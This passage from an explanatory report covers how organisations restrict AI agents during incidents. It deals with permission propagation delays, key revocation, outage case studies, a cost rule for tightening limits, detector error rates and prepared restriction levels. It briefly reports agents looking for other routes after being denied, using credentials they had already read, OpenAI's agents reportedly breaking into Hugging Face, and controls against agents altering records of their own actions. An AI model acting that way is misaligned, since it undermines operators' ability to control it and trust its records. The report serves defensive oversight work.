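    }
  }
}
```

A button in the AWS console writes this policy automatically and sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading. The policy affects everything that uses the role, but it doesn't block credentials issued after the cutoff. If the agent can still request the role, it can get new credentials a minute later, so the administrator has to withdraw that ability first.

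A policy change in IAM, the AWS service that manages permissions, takes time to spread because IAM is eventually consistent. AWS copies each change to many servers around the world, and a server that doesn't have the change yet applies the old rules. AWS publishes no maximum for this delay and advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they depend on it.

Microsoft Entra, which handles logins for Microsoft's cloud services, normally issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes. Continuous access evaluation lets a service reject an account's existing tokens sooner if it receives notice of certain events, such as an administrator disabling the account or revoking its sessions. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes after the event. The service enforces changes to the permitted network locations immediately, but changes to group membership can take up to a day to take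 effect.

The service and the program calling it must both support this feature. Because they can cancel a token early, Entra gives them tokens that last up to 28 hours. A company that removes its agent from a group during an incident, expecting the 15-minute figure to apply, could therefore wait much longer than it would for an ordinary token to expire. Disabling the agent's account is faster. Microsoft's support is also narrower for software accounts than for people's accounts, so the company needs to check that its agent's account is covered.

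### The "new enemy" problem

Even a delay of a few seconds can cause harm if people act as though the restriction were already in force. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube, describes this as the "new enemy" problem. A person loses access to a document, somebody then adds new content, and the removed person can read that content because a server applies an old list of readers.

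This can easily happen during an incident, when a team starts collecting sensitive material in a shared folder. Imagine that two servers, A and B, hold copies of the clinic company's folder and its list of readers:

| Time | Event | Readers on server A | Readers on server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:35:00 | An engineer removes the agent from the folder's readers. | Engineers | Engineers and the agent |
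| 21:35:02 | The engineer adds a file of affected patients, which reaches both servers. | Engineers | Engineers and the agent |
| 21:35:03 | The agent asks server B for the file, and the server returns it. | Engineers | Engineers and the agent |
| 21:35:05 | The removal reaches server B. | Engineers | Engineers |

The engineer did everything in the right order, but the agent still read a file that was created after it had lost access. If the old file had stayed readable on server B for five seconds, the harm would have been slight, because the agent could have read that file all afternoon. Exposing the new file was worse, since the engineer added it only because the agent was supposed to have lost access.

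Zanzibar prevents this by keeping track of order. When somebody saves new content, the application requests a token from Zanzibar that records a point in time, and stores it with the content. Whenever anyone later asks to read that version, Zanzibar must use a list of readers at least as recent as the token. Server B would have to fetch a newer list before answering the agent's request. For most other requests, Zanzibar can respond quickly by using a slightly old list stored nearby.

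Few organisations have such a system for their agents' rules, but people can follow the same order by hand. The engineer should remove the agent's access to the folder, confirm that the agent can no longer open it, and only then add the patients' file. If the restriction depends on hourly polling, the agent can keep its access for an hour instead of five seconds, so it would be safer to put the file somewhere the agent never had access to.

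### What a denial can't take back

A rule against reading a file blocks only future reads. Suppose the agent reads a `.env` file containing a database password at 14:00. An engineer notices and denies access to the file, and the rule reaches the harness by 14:10. At 14:11 the agent tries to open the file again and the harness blocks it. At 14:12 the agent connects to the database with the password, which is still in its context from the first read.

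The rule worked as intended but did not change what the agent could do with the database. After a denial, the agent can do whatever the new rules allow and anything possible with the credentials it has already read.

Ending the session doesn't remove copies of the password that have already left the agent's context, and nobody can be sure of finding them all. The company doesn't need to find them, because it can revoke the password at the database, which makes every copy useless there.

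### What to do about an exposed key

The steps for an exposed key follow from these delays:

1. Revoke the key. This is the only step that affects copies, including those nobody knows about. If a live service depends on the key, rotate it: give the service a new key, then revoke the old one as soon as the service has switched.
2. Deny the agent access to the place where it found the key.
3. Search the agent's memory, its saved summaries, logs, code changes and messages to other agents for copies. Search the records of the system that accepted the key as well, to learn who used it.
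4. Confirm that each change has worked.

The new key shouldn't go into the same `.env` file until the deny rule has arrived, which may take an hour. A company can avoid the wait by storing the key in a vault the agent has never been able to read. Some services make the switch easier by accepting two keys at once. AWS, for example, allows each user two long-term access keys, so a company can move its programs to the second before disabling the first.

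The search still matters after the old deployment key is revoked. If someone used the key to create an account or issue another token, revoking it may not remove either. Copies of the key in a log or in memory also show which other secrets could have spread the same way. Whoever does the search should use a short fragment of the key, which is usually enough, because the search tool may record what is entered.

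Finally, an engineer should try the old key and confirm that the service refuses it. In an eventually consistent system, one server may refuse the key while another still accepts it, so it is worth trying again from another region and after a few minutes. The engineer should also test the deny rule from inside a running agent, using a dummy file in the same folder, because a rule that appears in the console may not have reached the machine.

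Exposed patient records have no equivalent of the first step, because the company can't revoke a diagnosis or issue the patient a new one. It can lock the table, delete the copies it finds and ask its model provider to delete the rest, but a copy that somebody has kept stays accurate and harmful for years. The remaining work is mostly finding out whose records the agent read and telling them. Under HIPAA, the company has at most 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the clinics. Under the GDPR, it would have to notify the clinics without undue delay, and the clinics would usually have 72 hours from learning of the breach to report it to the regulator.

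## When changing the limits mid-incident helps and when it harms

Since nobody can call back a leaked diagnosis, it is tempting to restrict an agent at the first sign of trouble and ask questions later. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. An agent acts faster than people can review its actions.
2. Some of the harm it can do is permanent.
3. People can usually lift a temporary restriction.
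4. So if an agent may be causing harm, people should restrict it first and investigate afterwards.

All three premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't hold in every incident, because blocking an agent also does harm, and some of that harm is permanent too.

### Speed

Long before AI agents existed, software could do damage faster than people could stop it. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The losses came to more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that they pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Stopping the system even ten minutes earlier would probably have saved the firm a great deal of money.

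The SEC, the American markets regulator, found that before the markets opened, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and didn't act on them that day.

Agents also repair things faster than people do. Clinton's incident-response agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived. If the clinic company's agent is comparing logs while the appointment screens are blank, blocking it leaves the job to an engineer who may need an hour to reach the same point. Blocking the support agent stops patients from moving their appointments, so they phone the clinics instead. An agent's speed is a reason to restrict it quickly only if it is more likely to do harm than good in the extra time.

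### Permanent harm

Stopping an agent can do damage that is hard to reverse. Suppose the company had allowed its agent to move 40,000 old appointments from one production table to another, 500 at a time. The agent copies each batch into the new table and then deletes it from the old one. If an engineer cuts off its access between those steps, 500 appointments exist in both tables, and any program that reads both will count them twice.

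A database can prevent this if the agent puts both steps in one transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. An engineer can then stop the agent at any moment, and the database undoes any unfinished transaction. Work outside a single database, such as sending a series of emails, has no comparable protection, but the company can have the agent record each completed step so that someone else can continue from there.

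A sudden restriction can also lead to the loss of evidence beyond the context lost when a session ends. An intruder using the agent's password will notice when it stops working, and may then delete logs or switch to another stolen account. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch for a while before they act. That is reasonable if the intruder can reach only made-up patient records in staging, but it would be hard to justify while real records are leaving the system.

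### Temporary restrictions

An engineer can delete a bad rule in a minute, but the clinics will still have lost a morning because of it. Rules written during an incident are more likely to be bad because nobody has tested them. For instance, an engineer who forgot the condition in the Cedar rule against deleting rows in staging would block the row-deletion tool on every server.

A denied agent may also look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did and as some agents did in Yang and colleagues' tests. During an incident, Progent's usual suggestion to try something else could lead the agent to a route that nobody thought to block. A pause avoids this because it stops every new call.

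So the argument is a good reason to quickly pause the one agent under suspicion, but a much weaker reason to write a new rule in a hurry and send it to every system.

### Three outages that began with a rule change

Google and Cloudflare both had large outages in 2025 after they changed a policy, a permission or a protective rule. No AI agent caused any of these outages, but the companies' own accounts show how such changes go wrong.

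Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report on the first incident. A system called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to it for extra quota checks. Google correctly released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the fault went unnoticed during the release. On 12 June, Google added such a policy and accidentally left some fields blank. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

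Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an emergency switch for the new feature and used it to turn the feature off everywhere within 40 minutes of the incident's start. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) puts the disruption to its own services at 2 hours and 56 minutes.

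The second outage began on 18 November 2025 when, according to Cloudflare (2025), the company changed a database so that it could apply permissions to individual users more precisely. The change let users see previously hidden details of some underlying tables. A program that built a list for detecting bots then counted the same columns twice, and the list more than doubled. The software that handles customers' traffic could accept no more than 200 entries and failed when it received the longer list.

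The fault was also harder to diagnose because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually. The program rebuilt the list every five minutes, and the list was faulty only when it was built on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering. The staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page happened to go down too. If the clinic company tightens a rule and the change reaches only some of its agents, engineers may see the same confusing mix of success and failure.

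After that outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere. On 5 December a kill switch took down part of its network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it was rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool was incompatible with the protection, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch that reached every server within seconds. The switch exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The engineers had followed an established procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before.

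| Outage | Duration | Safeguards promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Recovery began within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. | Spread policy data in stages, let requests through if a check breaks, and stagger restarts |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Most traffic returned after about 3 hours, and everything worked after nearly 6. | Check internally made files as strictly as customers' input, and add kill switches |
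| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 25 minutes, for customers with 28% of the web traffic it handles | Release settings in stages with quick rollback, and improve emergency access |

(Cloudflare's later plan gives a shorter figure for November, about 2 hours and 10 minutes.)

Cloudflare's plan *Code Orange* (2025) made gradual release of changes to settings its first priority. The company had long released its software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent out changes to settings instantly. *Code Orange* (2026), an update from 1 May, reports that most internal changes to settings now go out gradually, and that software monitors the effects and reverses a change that causes trouble.

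The plan itself led to another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new clean-up task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to use with Cloudflare. The task's request to the server for the blocks awaiting deletion left one value empty, so the server returned every block. Because the task worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the customers' total, when an engineer stopped it. Repairs took up most of the 6 hours and 7 minutes that the outage lasted.

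A week later, a change to the safety filter for all Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). An agent that used those models could have stopped working because of the faulty filter, even though no agent had misbehaved.

### What carries over to agents

A mistaken rule in one agent's harness stops that agent, but the same mistake in the clinic company's production database may also stop the appointment screens. During an incident, the company should therefore prefer to apply new limits in the narrowest place that blocks every route the agent could use. If the misbehaving agent has its own database account, that account is usually the right place.

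A tightened rule that reaches every agent within seconds can cause an outage across all of them just as quickly. But the company rarely needs to restrict all its agents at once. It can pause the suspect agent immediately, apply the new rule to one other agent, check that ordinary work continues, and then extend the rule to the rest. If the same planted text is reaching all the agents, waiting is more dangerous, and the company should use a pause it has already tested.

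Google's experience also suggests testing the rule separately from the software that reads it. The clinic company might test a new version of its harness for weeks without loading the kind of rule that makes it crash.

An agent that can change production should fail closed when a check fails, even though Google and Cloudflare both decided to let more traffic through in that situation. They did so because losing a bot score matters less than losing a website. Cloudflare's other remedy, "fail stale", is to keep using the last settings that worked. This suits an agent in ordinary operation, but after a failed attempt to tighten its limits, those settings are the loose ones. The harness should then raise an alarm so that someone can pause the agent by another method.

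### A rule for deciding

An organisation should tighten a limit when the harm it expects to avert is greater than the expected cost of the change. In symbols:

**p × r × H > W + S + f × D**

Here *p* is the chance that the agent is doing harm or soon will, *H* is the harm still to come if so, and *r* is the share of *H* that the change would prevent. *H* excludes past harm because no restriction can prevent it. On the other side, *W* is the value of the agent's lost work, *S* is the loss from a slower recovery, *f* is the chance that the change itself is faulty, and *D* is the damage a faulty change would do.

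Consider two incidents at the clinic company. In one, the agent's machine is sending an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address while staging still contains the 200 real patients' records. An engineer proposes to block its outgoing traffic. In the other, a release has failed, the appointment screens are down, and the agent is helping to find the cause. A nervous manager proposes to revoke all its access. Every figure in this table is invented:

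| | Suspicious traffic | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is doing harm or soon will (*p*) | 20% | 1% |
| Harm still to come if so (*H*) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Share that the change prevents (*r*) | 75% | 90% |
| **Expected harm averted** | **$30,000** | **$180** |
| Lost work (*W*) | $500 | $500 |
| Slower recovery (*S*) | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Faulty change (*f* × *D*) | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 |
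| **Expected cost of the change** | **$2,500** | **$7,500** |

The company should block the suspicious traffic and leave the helpful agent's access unchanged. Blocking the traffic would be worthwhile even if the chance of a leak were only 2%, while revoking the agent's access would make sense only if the chance of harm were above about 42%. A rough estimate is therefore enough for both decisions, which helps an engineer working at night who can tell a likely leak from a remote possibility but can't tell 15% from 25%.

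The engineer should block the traffic first and check it afterwards. Suppose a leak would expose 10 records a minute, and the company puts the cost of each exposed record at $1,000. With a 20% chance that the traffic is a leak, leaving it open during a five-minute check has an expected cost of 20% × 50 × $1,000 = $10,000, while blocking it costs only $2,500. If the traffic could contain only made-up patients, checking first would be better.

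The rule also applies to each possible change separately. In the failed release, the company could remove only the agent's permission to merge code. If there is a 5% chance that the agent would merge a bad fix and add $40,000 to the damage, removing that permission avoids an expected $2,000 in damage. An engineer would then have to merge the right fix, which might cost $600 in delay, and the risk of a faulty change might add $250. The total cost would be $850, so the narrow restriction is worth making even though the broad one isn't.

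The harm is hard to price, because a leaked diagnosis could end someone's marriage or career, and no figure captures that well. An expected value also treats a small chance of ruin like a certain minor loss, whereas most companies would pay extra to avoid ruin. The company should therefore agree on rough values in advance, with people who understand the patients' interests, so that the engineer on call has to estimate only the likelihood.

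### Automatic stops

Software can restrict an agent without waiting for a person to decide, but it then acts on alarms that nobody has checked. If real harm is rare, most of those alarms may be false.

Suppose the agents at a large company run 100,000 sessions a month, and one session in 2,000 is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are also invented:

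| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 99,950 |
| Stopped by the detector | 45 | About 1,000 |

The detector stops about 22 harmless sessions for every harmful one, so a stopped session has about a 4% chance of being harmful. A detector that stopped one in 1,000 harmless sessions would still stop about two harmless sessions for every harmful one.

This can be worthwhile if false stops cost little. If each one costs $20 and each true stop averts $2,000 of harm, the company spends about $440 to avert $2,000. If each false stop interrupts an important repair and costs $200, the company spends about $4,400 to avert the same harm. A sensible automatic response therefore does little damage when it is wrong, such as holding the session until a person looks at it. People would still decide whether to delete sessions or revoke shared passwords.

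The balance changes during an incident. If planted text has already reached the company's agents and one session in 20 is harmful, the same detector stops nearly five harmful sessions for every harmless one. The company might reasonably let it pause sessions automatically that evening and go back to alerts only the following week.

Small error rates also add up over a long session. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls. At that rate, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would end by mistake if every block ended the session and the errors were independent. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by letting the agent continue after a block.

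A rule that is very rarely wrong can still annoy people. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes some defences against abuse that blocked requests only if they matched both a suspicious technical pattern and a second set of rules. These defences still wrongly blocked 3 or 4 of every 100,000 requests, and users who had done nothing unusual complained on social media.

Some triggers are based on what an agent does rather than on a guess about its intentions. After the February outage, Tuber and Trumic announced plans for a circuit breaker, which stops changes that happen too fast or affect too much. The clean-up task had withdrawn about 22 blocks of addresses a minute. At that rate, a breaker set to trip after 100 blocks would have stopped the task within five minutes, but it ran for 50 minutes. A similar limit on deletions would put little burden on the clinic company and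 would work whatever the agent's reason for deleting. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where one deletion was enough to do the damage, and a thief could stay below a limit on reading by reading slowly.

### Restriction levels prepared in advance

An organisation that improvises has to choose a restriction, write it, find someone with the authority to apply it and discover its side effects while the harm continues. It could have done most of this beforehand. In the Knight case, the SEC faulted the firm for having no procedures to guide employees' responses to such incidents, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

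The clinic company could prepare four levels for its operations agent:

| Level | What changes | Who may apply it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | Every change needs a person's approval. | Any engineer on call | It lapses after 24 hours unless someone renews it. |
| 2. Read-only | The agent can't write, merge code or message other agents. | Any engineer on call | It lapses after a review, due within 8 hours. |
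| 3. Paused | The harness makes no more calls, and only log traffic leaves the machine. | Any engineer on call | Two people agree to restart the agent. |
| 4. Cut off | The company also revokes the agent's credentials. | The incident leader or a named deputy | Two people approve new credentials after a test. |

Tightening the limits should be easier than loosening them, because an engineer who pauses the agent unnecessarily loses some work, while one who restarts it too soon may let the harm resume. A more senior person must approve the strongest level because it can't be reversed without issuing new credentials. That person needs a deputy in case they can't be reached. If neither answers within a few minutes, the engineer should be free to act.

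Whatever the level, the engineers still need to see what is happening. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs, and some internal systems depended on others that had failed. Customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login required a Cloudflare product that was down. Google's status page ran on the systems that had failed, so its first public report came about an hour late. The clinic company should check that its engineers can log in, read the logs and pause the agent even when the usual login service is down.

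Cloudflare has since set up backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare also ran a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026, after smaller exercises. More emergency access gives an intruder more to steal, so a company that follows this example has to record every use and keep the agent away from the emergency accounts.

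A drill at the clinic company could be much simpler. An engineer would apply each level in staging while the agent is halfway through a job, then time how long the change takes to work and check what else stops. If the reminder program shares the agent's database account, it is far better to learn this in a drill than during an incident. The December kill switch failed on a type of rule that nobody had tried it on, so the drill should cover every kind of job the agent does, including any that involve other agents.

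### Incidents that nobody foresaw

One objection to prepared levels is that they fit only the incidents their designers imagined. Cloudflare's December outage supports this objection, since the staff were following a prepared procedure. A plan may even make people less cautious, because familiar steps feel safe.

The objection is weaker if the levels are defined by what the agent can do rather than by the cause of the incident. A level called "response to a stolen password" is little help when nobody understands the fault. Read-only mode protects against any harm that requires a change, whether the cause is a thief, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake. It doesn't prevent leaks, so the engineer still has to judge what kind of harm is likely.

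Prepared levels fail more often because of connections between systems that nobody knew about, such as the shared database account. Drills reveal only some of these connections, so the company will still have to improvise sometimes. This is safer if the agent is already paused, because the engineer has time to write a narrower rule and ask a colleague to read it before anyone restarts the agent.

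### Ending a restriction

Temporary rules tend to outlast the incidents they were written for. GitHub was blocking legitimate users with rules it had added during past incidents. It believes the rules were necessary at the time, but legitimate traffic later came to match the old patterns, and no one had consistently set expiry dates or reviewed the rules. Finding the rules responsible was slow because GitHub can block a request at several layers, each with its own logs in a different format.

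The engineers eventually compared what each rule blocked with what it was supposed to block and deleted the rules that no longer had a purpose, as InfoQ (2026) also reported. GitHub now plans to treat every emergency rule as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep it.

Forgetting to lift a restriction on an agent can weaken security as well as waste time. If the clinic company's agent stays read-only for months, engineers will be tempted to run it under their own accounts so they can get work done. The agent would then have an engineer's full access despite the restriction. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had set up new services "just for now" and whether there was a plan to undo such changes.

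Expiry dates need care, though, because a harness that automatically restores an agent's access at midnight will do so even if an intruder still controls the agent. For this reason, only the two mildest levels in the clinic company's plan lapse, and read-only mode doesn't lapse until someone has reviewed it. When a stronger level reaches its date, two people should decide what to do, and the agent should stay stopped until they have.

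Before restoring access, the company should test the repair in roughly this order:

1. Recreate the harmful request in staging with made-up data, and confirm that the new limits block it.
2. Run a few ordinary tasks, and confirm that the agent can still finish them.
3. Check what has changed since the pause. The agent's context may describe a table that an engineer has since repaired, so a fresh session is often safer.
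4. Restore one agent at the lowest level that its work allows, and watch it for a day.
5. Bring back the others at staggered times.

The last step is based on Google's outage. If 20 agents resume at once and all start by querying the same database, they could overload it as the restarting programs did. OpenAI and Anthropic also lifted their restrictions in stages after their pauses in 2026, though mostly to keep unsafe work from resuming.

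### Shutdown switches at US banks

Some American banks are reportedly preparing in this way. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026) describes measures that several large and mid-sized banks have taken for agents they built themselves. The banks acted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. No bank has had such an incident, according to the report.

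Four unnamed sources told Reuters that banks are reviewing "kill switches", which would disconnect a faulty or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Four sources also said that banks are separating agents from critical systems and getting better at detecting harmful activity. Three said that banks have tested, reinforced or extended existing controls, such as those that prevent agents from altering records of their own actions.

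The evidence on how organisations prepare for losing an agent is weaker. Only one source said that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case they have to shut down the agents that do this work. One source described limits on how long agents can keep working, and one described limits on how much work they can do.

Backup processes are probably the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to tighten limits. Without one, a bank that stops its fraud-detection agent because of a suspicious log entry may let real fraud through until the agent returns. That risk would discourage the bank from stopping the agent until the evidence was strong. If staff or simpler software can take over for a day, the bank can act on a weaker suspicion. But people who have stopped doing a job by hand may be slow to resume it, so staff need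 to practice the backup regularly too.

A limit on an agent's working time or output helps in a different way, because it is already in force when the harm begins. If an agent can process only 50 loans before a person has to renew its permission, a fault that nobody notices can affect at most 50 loans.

It is too early to tell how well any of this works. The report doesn't say which banks have taken which steps, it gives no test results, and much of what it describes is still under review. Naresh Raheja, the only outside specialist it names, used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. He says that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing didn't reveal. If he is right, banks should expect to use their shutdown switches on problems they haven't rehearsed.
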